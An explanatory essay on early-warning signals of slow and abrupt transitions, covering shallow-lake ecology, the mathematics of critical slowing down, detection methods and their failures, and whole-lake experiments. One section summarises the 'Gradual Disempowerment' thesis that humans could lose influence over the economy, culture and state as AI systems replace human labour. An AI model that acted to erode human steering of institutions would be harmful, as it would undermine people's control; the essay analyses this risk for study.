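# Early-warning signals of slow transitions and the limits of detecting gradual social change

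## What is a slow transition, and what would count as a warning of it?

An early-warning signal is a statistic that researchers expect to change before a system goes through a transition. The idea comes mostly from ecology and climate science. Some ecosystems seem to absorb pressure for years and then change quickly, and since about 2004 researchers have looked for signs of the coming change in the ordinary fluctuations of field measurements, surveys and satellite data. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reports that a literature search up to April 2023 found 887 matching publications, from many fields besides these two.

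Most research on early-warning signals concerns abrupt changes. But many of the changes people worry about in ecosystems and societies happen in small steps, and whether any statistic could warn of them depends on the kind of slow change. The example of a shallow lake that takes in a little more fertiliser each year is enough to show the differences between these kinds.

### A lake and its feedbacks

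The *state* of the lake is whatever we want to track, such as how clear the water is or how much of the lake bed has plants on it. The *driver* is the outside condition whose slow change affects the state, in this case the phosphorus that washes in from fields and sewage works. How the state responds depends on *feedbacks*, which are effects of the state on its own further change.

A *stabilising feedback* works against a disturbance. In a clear shallow lake, rooted plants hold down the mud, compete with algae for nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, so the water clears again after a storm stirs it up. Dakos and colleagues compare this to a ball in a well, which rolls back faster after a push if the sides are steeper. An *amplifying feedback* adds to a disturbance. Murky water lets less light reach the plants, and with fewer plants, waves and bottom-feeding fish stir up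 more mud, which makes the water murkier still. A loop that amplifies the loss of one state can also stabilise the state that replaces it. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how this loop keeps a murky lake murky, because new plants cannot get started in the dark.

Only a small subset of amplifying feedbacks get strong enough to sustain change by themselves, according to Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023), and even those reach a limit, as an epidemic does once most people have caught the disease. A system with a feedback that strong has a *tipping point*, a threshold past which its own feedbacks carry it to a different state. The term began as a metaphor, and the earliest use that van Nes, Arani and colleagues found was in studies of racial segregation. In *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (2016), they argue for keeping the broad sense, runaway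 change beyond a threshold, over several narrower mathematical definitions.

A system shows *hysteresis* when undoing a change requires moving the driver back further than the point at which the change began. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which covers about 3,050 hectares and is on average 1.5 metres deep, is a well-documented case. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007), in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, found that its underwater meadows disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus in the water was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and came back only when it was below 0.10. In 1979 water managers cut the phosphorus entering the lake from more than 3 grams to about 1 gram per square metre a year. The algae soon thinned out, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream (a bottom-feeding fish) kept the mud in suspension. The whole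 lake became clear again only in 1996, after a string of severe winters had ended the dominance of one blue-green alga and fishing had reduced the bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

Ibelings and colleagues caution that field data alone cannot formally establish cause and effect here. More generally, a lag can look like hysteresis. The plants of Lake Veluwe needed years to build up a stock of seeds and spores. If phosphorus falls faster than plants can spread, a plot of plants against phosphorus will follow a different path during recovery than during decline, even in a lake with only one resting state.

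Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, sorted over-fertilised lakes by how they respond to cuts in phosphorus input. A reversible lake recovers immediately and in proportion to the cut. A hysteretic lake recovers only after extreme cuts that last for some time, and an irreversible lake does not recover however much the input is cut. Whether a lake is irreversible therefore depends on the intervention, and one that phosphorus cuts cannot restore may still respond to removing the fish.

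### Four shapes of change

Suppose that the fertiliser rises by the same small amount every year. At least four histories of the lake fit that description.

Most of the theory is about the *abrupt shift after slow pressure*, in which the water stays nearly as clear as ever for years and then quickly turns turbid. If $x$ is the state and $p$ is the driver, the state changes at a rate $dx/dt = f(x, p)$, and the lake is at rest wherever $f(x, p) = 0$. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual assumption about the driver as $p = p_0 \pm a \cdot t$, where $t$ is time and $a$ is far smaller than 1. The driver moves so slowly that the lake always has time to settle close to a resting point, until the driver reaches the value at which that resting point vanishes or becomes unstable. In the lake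 model of *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, clear and turbid states are both possible at phosphorus loads between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre a day. If the load rises above that range, the clear state breaks down abruptly, and the lake then stays turbid until the load is much smaller. Lake Veluwe's load after 1979 works out at about 2.7 milligrams per square metre a day, which is within the range and so is consistent with the lake having stayed turbid. However, the model lake is not Lake Veluwe, and the match could be luck.

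In a *smooth reversible trend*, a lake gets slightly greener with each kilogram of phosphorus added and slightly clearer with each kilogram removed. This may be the common case. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first simulated lakes with and without two alternative states to see how averaging over more years would change the data. If two states exist, averaging should separate the lakes into two groups, and a single line relating nutrients to algae should fit no better than before. In the real data, the line fitted better. Among the 99 lakes with five years of records, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in chlorophyll (the green pigment used to measure algae) in single years and about 83% in five-year averages,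 and no second group appeared.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that the response of algae to nutrients can be explained without alternative states. This seriously weakens the textbook account, since ecologists generally treat shallow lakes as the best example of alternative states. But it doesn't quite contradict the record from Lake Veluwe, where the algae also declined with little delay after phosphorus fell. The hysteresis there was in the plants and the mud, which Davidson and colleagues did not measure in their 902-lake comparison.

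A *threshold with late effects* is harder to see. The driver has already passed the tipping point, but the state has barely moved because the system responds slowly. Hughes, Linares and colleagues (2013) argue in *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts* that many regime shifts (lasting changes from one state to another) happen this way, especially at regional and global scales, and that people easily miss, ignore or deny them. They add that the delay gives managers a chance to pull the driver back before the new state locks in. But if the plants take twenty years to die back after the load passes the limit, someone who measures only water clarity will see much the same gentle decline as in a smooth, reversible trend.

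The last type is the *ratchet*, in which each step is hard to undo even though no threshold exists. Phosphorus in farm soil behaves roughly like this. In an invented example, farmers add 10 kilograms more per hectare each year than the crops take up, and 1% of the accumulated surplus leaks away annually. After 30 years the soil holds about 260 kilograms of surplus per hectare. If the farmers then stop adding to it, half is still there about 70 years later. This happens without a tipping point, because people can add 10 kilograms a year much more easily than they can remove 10.

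Real cases are messier than the calculation, but they do show the build-up. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* quotes the ecologist Stephen Carpenter as saying that this type of enrichment will not reverse without substantial changes in how people manage the soil. Lake mud can store phosphorus in a similar way. According to the Resilience Alliance, a research network, a treatment plant built in 1973 at Shagawa Lake in Minnesota cut phosphorus from outside by 80%, but the lake's oxygen-starved conditions had still not reversed by 1981 because the sediments kept releasing phosphorus. Either lake may also have a tipping point, so neither case proves a pure ratchet.

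The word "slow" refers to the driver in an abrupt shift, but to the state in the other three cases. Strictly, a *slow transition* is one in which the state changes over years or decades, and each year's change is small compared with ordinary variation. An observer sees this as *slow drift*, a sustained small change in one direction that need not involve a tipping point.

### What a warning has to do

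A *false alarm* is a warning that is not followed by a transition, and a *miss* is a transition that comes without warning. *Lead time* is the time between a warning and the point at which reversal becomes hard or impossible. Proverbio and colleagues measure it up to the date of collapse, which suits their subject, beehives. A slow transition may have no such date, and if it does, the date would be the wrong endpoint. A lake, for example, can be past easy recovery while the water still looks fine. The lead time also has to be long enough for the remedy to work. Five years' notice is little use if a cut in fertiliser takes ten years to affect the water. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six indicators on a model of lake enrichment and identified the system's inertia, meaning how fast it reacts to a change in management, as a key factor in whether a warning helps.

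Proverbio and colleagues argue that a signal must pass three separate tests before anyone relies on it. The first is *dynamical plausibility*, or whether the system can produce the signal at all. Most signals researchers use depend on critical slowing down, the slower recovery from small disturbances that some systems show as they near a threshold. Theory predicts this slowing when disturbances are mild and the driver moves slowly towards a bifurcation, a driver value at which resting points appear, vanish or exchange stability. Sudden shocks and smooth changes without a bifurcation need not produce it. Dakos and colleagues note that warnings do not precede every tipping point and also appear before some smoother transitions, so the signal does not identify the kind of change.

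*Detectability* depends on the data. A lake may recover from disturbances more slowly every year, but monthly samples taken over three years may be too sparse or cover too short a period to show it. Seasons and measurement noise can hide or imitate a signal. Researchers often can't observe the quantity of interest directly and must use a proxy that tracks it loosely.

A signal has *predictive utility* if seeing it improves a forecast early enough to act on, and by more than looking at the state directly would. This is hard to achieve when shifts are rare. Suppose that 5 lakes in 100 are heading for a shift, and that the signal rises in 4 of those 5 but also in 19 of the other 95. Only 4 of the 23 lakes with a rising signal, about one in six, go on to shift. A signal can fit the theory and show up clearly in the data but still lack predictive utility, which is roughly what happened with the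 honeybee colonies that Proverbio and colleagues studied.

These tests suit signals of a coming event. A smooth trend may not lead to an event, so the useful warning is that the trend has begun. This warning is limited by *detection delay*, the time between the start of a change and the moment a statistical rule flags it. For a threshold with late effects, the warning comes from comparing the driver with an estimate of where the threshold lies. For a ratchet, it comes from tracking the accumulated stock and how difficult it would be to remove. None of these warnings requires the system to slow down first.

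### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replace them, without any takeover. They say these institutions serve people tolerably well today partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes, officials and soldiers has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to cooperate. If AI systems come to do that work, institutions depend less on people, and people are also less able to steer them, because a strike or a refused order no longer stops anything. Losses of influence also spread from one area to another, because companies with more economic power can shape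 policy and opinion in ways that bring them still more economic power. Kulveit and colleagues claim that the loss could become effectively irreversible and that, in the extreme case, people might be unable to secure even their basic needs.

This forecast is contested. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the conference version, is a position paper that responds to several objections. One is that technological disruption has usually left people better off. The paper replies that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move into more complex work, but AI systems might do that work too. To the objection that people would notice and coordinate, it replies that competition penalises whoever holds back. A third objection is that states, markets and culture would keep one another in check. The paper responds that a repair in one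 place can shift the burden to another. For example, a state that supports its citizens out of taxes on AI profits gains leverage over them. These arguments rest on incentives and historical parallels, such as states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. They make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how far it has gone or how fast it would run.

Kulveit and colleagues propose things to measure but name no measured threshold. They list the key thresholds or tipping points among the open research questions, and they concede that many of the systems concerned have no external reference point against which to measure alignment with human interests. In terms of the lake example, the driver is the spread of AI systems that can do what people do, and the state is human influence. The thesis contains an amplifying feedback and a claim about irreversibility, which is compatible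 with an abrupt shift, a threshold whose effects arrive late, or a ratchet. If it is a ratchet, there is no threshold to detect, and the quantity to track is how much influence people have already lost and could not easily get back.

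## Why do some systems slow down before they change, and which give no such sign?

The simplest equation with a tipping point shows why critical slowing down happens, how large the effect is and what it depends on.

### The arithmetic of slowing down

The equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = m - x^2$$

where $x$ is the state of the system and $m$ is the driver's distance from the threshold. Growing pressure lowers $m$ towards zero. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, start from the same equation, apart from the sign of the driver.

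The system rests wherever the right-hand side is zero, which for positive $m$ happens at $\sqrt{m}$ and $-\sqrt{m}$. A state slightly above $\sqrt{m}$ falls back to it and a state slightly below climbs back up, so this point is stable. A state that drops below $-\sqrt{m}$ keeps falling, so that point is the boundary below which the system cannot recover. As $m$ shrinks, the two points move closer together until they meet at $m = 0$ and then vanish, after which the state can only fall. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation.

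Suppose a small shock moves the state to $\sqrt{m} + y$. Putting that into the equation gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -2\sqrt{m}\,y - y^2$$

When $y$ is small, $y^2$ is much smaller and we can ignore it. The disturbance then dies away exponentially at the recovery rate $k = 2\sqrt{m}$. This rate falls to zero as $m$ does, an effect called critical slowing down.

In practice, people rarely see one recovery on its own, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. But slow recovery also affects ordinary fluctuations. If small random shocks of size $s$ arrive constantly, the state fluctuates around $\sqrt{m}$ with variance $s^2/2k$, and readings taken a time $\Delta$ apart have a lag-1 autocorrelation of $e^{-k\Delta}$. When $k$ is small, shocks fade slowly, so they add up to wider swings and each reading is more like the one before.

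| Distance to threshold $m$ | Resting state | Recovery rate | Variance | Autocorrelation at interval 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | $0.25\,s^2$ | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.50\,s^2$ | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | $1.25\,s^2$ | 0.82 |

As $m$ falls from 1 to 0.04, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 0.4, the variance rises fivefold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.82. Much of this change comes late, and the variance has only doubled when the driver is three-quarters of the way to the threshold.

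The resting state also falls, from 1 to 0.2. With $s = 0.1$, the state's standard deviation is 0.05 at first, and the total fall is 16 times that. A plot of the state would show the fall well before the variance doubled, but it wouldn't show whether a threshold lies ahead. Researchers hoped that critical slowing down would show this, even when nobody knows the equation or the threshold.

The formulas hold only if the shocks come and go much faster than the system recovers, and the system recovers much faster than the driver moves. The second condition fails close to the threshold, because the recovery time $1/k$ grows without limit while the driver keeps moving.

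### From a time series to a warning

*Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. It demonstrates the procedure on a simulated pasture where grazing pressure rises over 1,000 time steps and the vegetation collapses at about step 970.

The analyst first cuts the series off before the collapse, which would inflate every statistic. The readings should be evenly spaced. Filling gaps by interpolation is risky because the invented values are calculated from their neighbours and so resemble them, which can create autocorrelation that the system never had. Sampling too rarely lowers the measured autocorrelation. With readings 5 time units apart instead of 0.5, the autocorrelation in the table would rise only from practically zero to 0.14, which would be easy to miss in a short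 series. The variance doesn't depend on the interval, but infrequent sampling leaves fewer readings for estimating it.

The next step is detrending, which means subtracting a smooth curve from the data and keeping the residuals. This is necessary because a series with a strong trend or seasonal cycle has high autocorrelation whether or not its recovery is slowing. Dakos and colleagues used a Gaussian smoother (a weighted moving average) with a bandwidth of 10% of the series. A smoother that follows the data too closely also removes the slow fluctuations that indicate slowing recovery. This problem gets worse as recovery slows, because the fluctuations become longer and look more like a trend.

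The analyst then computes the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation inside a window, moves the window forward one step, and repeats until the end of the series. The window is usually half the length of the series, which was 485 points for the pasture. A short window gives noisy estimates, and a long one mixes early and late data and can hide a rise near the end. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, suggest at least 30 to 50 observations per window.

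Kendall's tau summarises the trend in these window estimates. It is the share of window pairs in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower, so a series that always rises scores 1. Autocorrelation in the pasture data scored 0.94, but random wandering can easily produce a high tau because neighbouring windows share nearly all their data. In a series of 970 points, only the first and last windows of 485 have no points in common. The standard significance test for tau assumes independent values, so it would give far too many false alarms.

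Surrogate series address this problem. Dakos and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial series from a statistical model fitted to the residuals, with the same general memory as the data but no approach to a threshold. They analysed each one using the same windows and counted how often tau was at least as high as in the real series. The result depends on how the surrogates are built, because surrogates without memory would make almost any naturally sluggish system seem to be nearing a threshold.

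The last step is to repeat the analysis with other bandwidths and windows. Someone who tries many combinations and reports only the best can find a signal in noise. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes complain that many studies report a single combination without testing others.

Researchers have also proposed *skewness*, a lopsided distribution of readings, as a signal. It follows from the $-y^2$ term we ignored above, which weakens the pull back from a downward push and strengthens the pull back from an upward one. The state therefore spends longer on the side nearer the edge. Another proposed signal is *flickering*, in which strong shocks push the system into the other state and it then returns. This happens more often as the threshold gets nearer. In a flickering series that Dakos and colleagues simulated, the standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 of 10,000 and then declined, so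 someone looking only at a window near the end could have concluded that the danger was passing.

*Spatial signals* use one snapshot of many places instead of a long record. Near a threshold, neighbouring patches should become more alike, and the variance across patches should grow. This works best when all the patches would look the same if undisturbed. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that the expected variance across a network is the sum of two parts, one from fixed differences between its members and one from their random fluctuations. Only the second part grows without limit near the threshold. In his simulations, five common spatial indicators gave conflicting results, and the same indicator on the same network could reverse direction when a different driver caused the decline. Subtracting each member's earlier baseline makes variance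 a better indicator but does little for the others.

### Shocks and fast drivers

The derivation assumed small shocks and a slow driver. The full signal is visible only when shocks are small, because a large shock can carry the state over the edge while the resting point is still stable. This is called *noise-induced tipping*. In the equation, the edge is $2\sqrt{m}$ below the resting point. With $s = 0.1$, that distance is 40 standard deviations at $m = 1$ and fewer than 4 at $m = 0.04$. With $s = 0.3$, it would be little more than 1 standard deviation at $m = 0.04$, so the system would probably have tipped long before the variance had risen fivefold.

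In practice, a driver commonly brings a system closer to its threshold until an ordinary shock pushes it across, as Dakos and colleagues note in their 2024 review. In that case there may be some warning. But a large enough shock can arrive at any time. Forest fires and marine heatwaves can destroy an ecosystem that was recovering well the month before.

Noise can also cause false alarms. Since the variance is $s^2/2k$, doubling the size of the shocks quadruples the variance even if recovery doesn't change. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes point out that a more variable climate could raise the variance in many ecological records this way, and that a change of measuring instrument can have a similar effect. Autocorrelation is a useful check because, in the simple equation, it doesn't depend on $s$. It does depend on whether the shocks have memory, as when one dry year tends to follow another.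 Kuehn, Lux and Neamtu proved in *Warning signs for non-Markovian bifurcations* (2022) that with some kinds of memory, the expected growth in the signal changes form or disappears.

*Rate-induced tipping* happens when the driver moves too fast for the system to follow, even though the system would be stable if the driver stopped at any point along the way. A plant species might survive in every climate its region will pass through, and still die out because suitable conditions move north faster than its seeds can spread. To see this in the equation, keep $m$ at 1 and let a driver $p$ shift the resting point:

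$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 - (x - p)^2$$

Whenever $p$ stands still, the system has a stable resting point at $p + 1$ and a recovery rate of 2. If $p$ moves at speed $r$, the distance $u = x - p$ follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (1 - r) - u^2$$

This is the original equation with $1 - r$ in place of $m$. The state can keep up while $r$ is below 1, and above that speed it falls behind and tips.

Reviewers disagree about whether rate-induced tipping gives a warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes say that it doesn't, because the recovery rate at each fixed value of the driver never approaches zero. Dakos and colleagues say that it could, and cite a 2016 paper by Ritchie and Sieber. Both can be right in this small model. The recovery rate at any fixed $p$ is always 2, but when the driver moves at speed $r$, fluctuations decay at $2\sqrt{1-r}$. If $r$ rises gradually from 0 to 0.96, that rate falls from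 2 to 0.4, as in the table. If $r$ jumps from 0.5 to 1.1, there is no warning before the change.

Any forecast from a trend in the signals has a similar problem, because it assumes that the driver will continue as before. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, studied linked systems in which one tipping element drives the next. When the first element tips, the driver of the second suddenly becomes much faster, and extrapolation from the second element's earlier behaviour can fail.

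The direction of the signal also differs between systems. The ball's well becomes shallower before a fold, but in some population models rising pressure makes the well narrower and steeper. Recovery then speeds up before the collapse, and variance and autocorrelation fall. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) gives an example in which the variance of a prey population falls before extinction while its autocorrelation rises. An analyst who tests only for increases would take the falling variance as reassuring.

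### Slowing down without a threshold

A smooth, reversible change can also produce a signal. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, demonstrated this with a standard grazing model:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V\left(1 - \frac{V}{K}\right) - \frac{cV^2}{V^2 + 1}$$

Here $V$ is the amount of vegetation, $c$ is the grazing pressure and $K$ is how much vegetation the land could carry without grazing. Changing $K$ alone changes the kind of transition. At $K = 10$ the vegetation collapses abruptly and shows hysteresis. At $K = 5.2$ it declines sharply but without a jump, and at $K = 2$ it declines smoothly and recovers along the same path.

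Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three versions. The equation shows why this happens even at $K = 2$. With no grazing, the vegetation settles at 2 and its recovery rate is 1. At a grazing pressure of 1, the vegetation falls to 1 and the recovery rate to 0.5, which doubles the variance. With more grazing, the recovery rate rises again, reaching about 0.7 when the vegetation has fallen to 0.5. Recovery slows wherever the system is most sensitive to the driver, and a system can be fairly sensitive without having a threshold.

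The rise was less steep in the smooth case. That difference could help someone comparing many similar pastures, but someone with only one pasture can't tell whether a rise is steep enough to rule out a smooth change. Kéfi and colleagues also found the usual signals before two other kinds of bifurcation, one where a population dwindles continuously to zero and one where a steady population begins to cycle. They conclude that we can tell from the signals that something is happening, but not what is coming or when. They think the state itself may be more informative here. A population heading smoothly for zero is visibly getting smaller, and one about to cycle overshoots when it recovers.

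If the warning is meant to predict a collapse, a signal before a gentle decline is a false alarm. Kéfi and colleagues suggest a more modest reading, that slower recovery means the system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance. A manager may still want to know that, but it doesn't justify emergency measures the way an approaching collapse would.

### Measuring the wrong variable

A real system has many variables, not just the one in the equation, and near a fold only one combination of them slows down. An observer who measures something else gets a mixture of that combination and fluctuations unrelated to the threshold.

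To calculate how much the mixture hides the warning signal, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen split the observed quantity into a part $X$, which follows the fold equation, and an independent part $Y$, whose fluctuations stay the same size. The observed variance is then the sum of a term that grows as $m$ shrinks and a constant term. This sum still goes to infinity at the threshold, so the signal is still there in principle, but it may appear too late to be useful.

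Suppose that $Y$ adds a constant variance of $5s^2$ to the variance of $X$ given in the table. As $m$ falls from 1 to 0.04, the total variance rises from $5.25s^2$ to $6.25s^2$, an increase of 19%, compared with 400% for $X$ alone. Suppose also that the analyst raises the alarm when variance is 50% above its starting value. With $X$ alone, the alarm comes at $m = 0.44$, a little over halfway to the threshold. With $Y$ mixed in, it comes at $m = 0.008$, when the driver has gone more than 99% of the way and shocks may well have tipped the system already.

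The same mixture distorts estimates of the remaining distance based on the variance. According to the fold equation, $m$ is inversely proportional to the square of the variance. At $m = 0.04$, an analyst who took the observed variance to be that of $X$ would calculate that 71% of the original distance remained, when the true figure is 4%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that this error always makes the system seem further from tipping than it is.

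A similar problem appears in ecological models with several species or age groups. Boettiger and colleagues describe work by Boerlijst and others on a model with juveniles, adults and predators. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse only when the shocks hit the juveniles, and then only in the juvenile numbers. When identical shocks hit all three groups, neither measure rose. An observer would have to know which variable to watch, which requires much of the knowledge about the system that generic signals were supposed to make unnecessary.

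### Systems that are slow compared with their driver

Slow transitions also have a difficulty of their own. van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021), in *No warning for slow transitions*, asked how often the standard procedure detects critical slowing down in systems that really are approaching a tipping point but respond sluggishly. They took four well-known models, of an overharvested resource, an over-fertilised lake, a population that cannot recover from low numbers, and tree cover under changing rainfall. In each model they multiplied the whole equation by a speed factor $\varepsilon$:

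$$dX = \varepsilon\,\big(f(X, c)\,dt + \sigma\,dW\big)$$

The function $f$ contains the feedbacks, $c$ is the driver and $\sigma\,dW$ represents the random shocks. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives the ordinary model, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives one that runs ten times more slowly. The tipping point is at the same value of the driver in both.

The researchers ran the models at ten speeds from 0.1 to 1, with 100 runs at each, and changed the driver steadily until it passed the tipping point. They kept the 2,500 data points before the shift in every run, so that slow and fast systems had equally long records. After detrending the data, they calculated autocorrelation and standard deviation in a moving window half the length of the record, and used Kendall's tau to measure the trend in each. They counted a trend as significant if it was stronger than 97.5% of those in 100 surrogate series.

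In the overharvesting model, the two indicators rose significantly in 94% and 96% of the runs at full speed, but in only 42% and 39% at a fifth of that speed. The other three models showed the same pattern. All these runs were heading for a real tipping point, so at the slower speed the procedure missed more than half of them.

The table above suggests why warning signs are harder to detect in slow systems. If the simple system runs at a tenth of its speed, its recovery rate falls from 0.2 to 0.04 instead of from 2 to 0.4. Autocorrelation at an interval of 0.5 then rises only from 0.90 to 0.98, because it starts close to its maximum of 1. The variance could still rise fivefold, but it becomes hard to estimate. Near the threshold, one recovery takes about 25 time units, as long as a window of 50 readings, so each window contains roughly one independent swing. Sampling more often doesn't help,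 because the extra readings fall within the same swing.

Speeding up the driver has much the same effect as slowing down the system, because detection depends on how fast the system responds compared with the driver. Van der Bolt and colleagues kept $\varepsilon$ at 1 and raised the harvesting pressure from 1.6 to 2.8 at four different rates. When the increase took 4,000 time steps, both indicators rose significantly in every run. When it took 500 steps, one rose significantly in 60% of runs and the other in 68%. Part of this drop came from having fewer readings, but detection was still worse with the same number of readings. Van der Bolt and colleagues argue that human pressure on the climate is now fast compared with the response of oceans and ice sheets, so slowing down may be hard to detect there even if it is happening.

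The paper's title overstates its result. About 40% of the slow runs did give a signal, compared with the roughly 2.5% expected by chance. A slow system also takes longer to shift, which would normally provide more data, but van der Bolt and colleagues removed that advantage by making all the records the same length. On the other hand, 2,500 readings is a generous number, since collecting that many would take almost seven years at one a day, or 2,500 years at one a year.

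Warning is even harder when the effects of crossing a threshold appear late. Van der Bolt and colleagues mention fragmented forests in England that had not reached their new equilibrium after 1,000 years. With a delay that long, the system may have crossed the threshold before anyone starts looking for slowing down.

### A ratchet gives no signal

All of these failures involve a system that could slow down, or one that a shock or a fast driver pushes over an edge. A ratchet needn't have an edge or any change in recovery. Take an invented index that starts at 100 and loses one point a year:

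$$x_t = 100 - t + e_t$$

The noise $e_t$ has a constant standard deviation of 5 and a constant lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.4. After 60 years the index is down to about 40. Subtracting the straight line leaves only $e_t$, so apart from chance variation, the variance stays at 25 and the autocorrelation at 0.4. Both indicators would stay just as flat if the index fell to zero. The index still recovers from each small shock as quickly as before, but to a lower level each year.

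More data or a better choice of window wouldn't reveal a signal, because none exists. If the yearly losses vary at random and add up over time, autocorrelation is high from the start, but nothing makes it rise.

Skipping detrending can even produce a false signal of critical slowing down. In a 25-year window, a fall of one point a year adds 52 to the variance, bringing it to 77. That is too high, but it is the same in every window, so the variance shows no trend. If the fall speeds up to two points a year, the variance rises to 233. An analyst might then report that the variance had tripled and that a tipping point was near, when the index was only falling faster. Proper detrending removes the false signal, but it also removes the fall in the mean, which was the only evidence of the loss.

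## How well have the signals worked in ecosystems and the climate?

The best evidence that these signals appear outside models comes from experiments in which researchers pushed lakes towards a shift. In such experiments, the researchers know which driver is changing and when the change began, and they can compare the lake with a similar one that they leave alone.

### Adding bass to Peter Lake

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers added largemouth bass, which eat other fish, to a lake that held mostly small, plankton-eating fish until it resembled a neighboring lake dominated by adult bass. At the start of 2008, Peter Lake, a small research lake in the northern United States, had only 39 adult bass. The researchers added 12 in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held nearly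 1,300 young bass. As these grew, the small fish hid near the shore or were eaten, larger water fleas replaced smaller ones, and the amount of algae swung up and down. By about mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of plankton and algae.

The team sampled both lakes every day for three summers, and floating sensors measured chlorophyll every five minutes. Each day they calculated the warning statistics from the previous 28 daily readings. In Peter Lake, the variance of chlorophyll was high for most of the summer of 2009 and into early 2010. The recovery rate was close to zero for about 25 days from early July 2009, and again in 2010 until late July. The fluctuations also shifted from fast to slow. The neighbouring lake had the same weather but showed no such changes, so a run of storms can't explain the result. Peter Lake wasn't naturally more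 variable either, since its chlorophyll had varied slightly less than its neighbour's in the three years before the experiment.

About 410 days passed between the first near-zero recovery rate and the point at which the lakes looked alike, so Carpenter and colleagues report a warning more than a year before the transition was complete. Counting to completion makes the warning look earlier, though, because the food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared. The experiment did not test whether removing the bass at that point would have reversed the change, so the true lead time is unknown.

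Carpenter and colleagues also say that they created ideal conditions. They changed the driver slowly compared with how fast the plankton changed and how often they took samples, and they had a reference lake. They expect the signals to fail where the driver changes too fast or measurement errors are large.

### Stopping a bloom

Michael Pace, who had worked on the bass experiment, then led a test of whether people could act on a warning in time. *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) reports the results. The researchers added nitrogen and phosphorus to an experimental lake daily to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria (blue-green algae, which can be toxic). They left a second lake unfertilised and fertilised a third, Tuesday Lake, throughout.

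They tracked chlorophyll, dissolved oxygen and a pigment specific to blue-green algae, and calculated the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation of each over 28 days. They had decided beforehand how much these statistics had to differ from those of the unfertilised lake to count as a warning. When the warning came, they stopped adding nutrients. The algae soon declined to about the level in the unfertilised lake, while a large bloom formed in Tuesday Lake. In a University of Virginia news release, Pace says the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

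This is close to how a manager would have to use a signal, with a rule fixed in advance and no knowledge of what comes next. But it is a single trial, and Tuesday Lake differs from the experimental lake, so nobody knows how large the bloom would have become without the intervention. In an earlier study, *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings for cyanobacteria blooms*, Carpenter, Batt and colleagues (2015) reported signals more than 55 days before a bloom in Peter Lake, but also a false alarm in Tuesday Lake, where no cyanobacterial bloom followed the signal.

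The success also doesn't establish that a tipping point was near, because algae usually decline when the fertiliser stops, even in lakes that respond smoothly. The researchers also controlled the entire fertiliser supply and could stop it in a day, which a manager can't do when the lake lies below farmland where phosphorus has built up in the soil for decades.

*Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017) reports on six other fertilisation experiments, five of which produced blooms. In all but one instance, at least one indicator rose before the peak, between 1 and 61 days ahead. Sixty-one days might be enough time to act on the nutrients, but one day is barely enough to warn people. Counting a rise in any one indicator as a success is also a lenient standard when a team is watching several, because each could rise by chance. Larger blooms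 set off more signals, which is consistent with *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* (Pace, 2017), where weak blooms set off few.

A later study, *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics*, counted false alarms by combining records from lakes with and without added nutrients. Alarms based on standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when researchers were pushing a lake towards a bloom as when they were not. Alarms based on autocorrelation were rarer, and they were not more frequent in the lakes heading for a bloom for any measured variable.

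This result supports standard deviation as a warning signal, but it doesn't fit the theory well. Slowing recovery should raise both standard deviation and autocorrelation, and autocorrelation is supposed to be the more reliable of the two. A lake with more algae may simply have larger swings in algae, whether or not it recovers more slowly. That can't fully explain the bass experiment, where the standard deviation also rose relative to the mean, but it may explain much of the result in the fertilised lakes.

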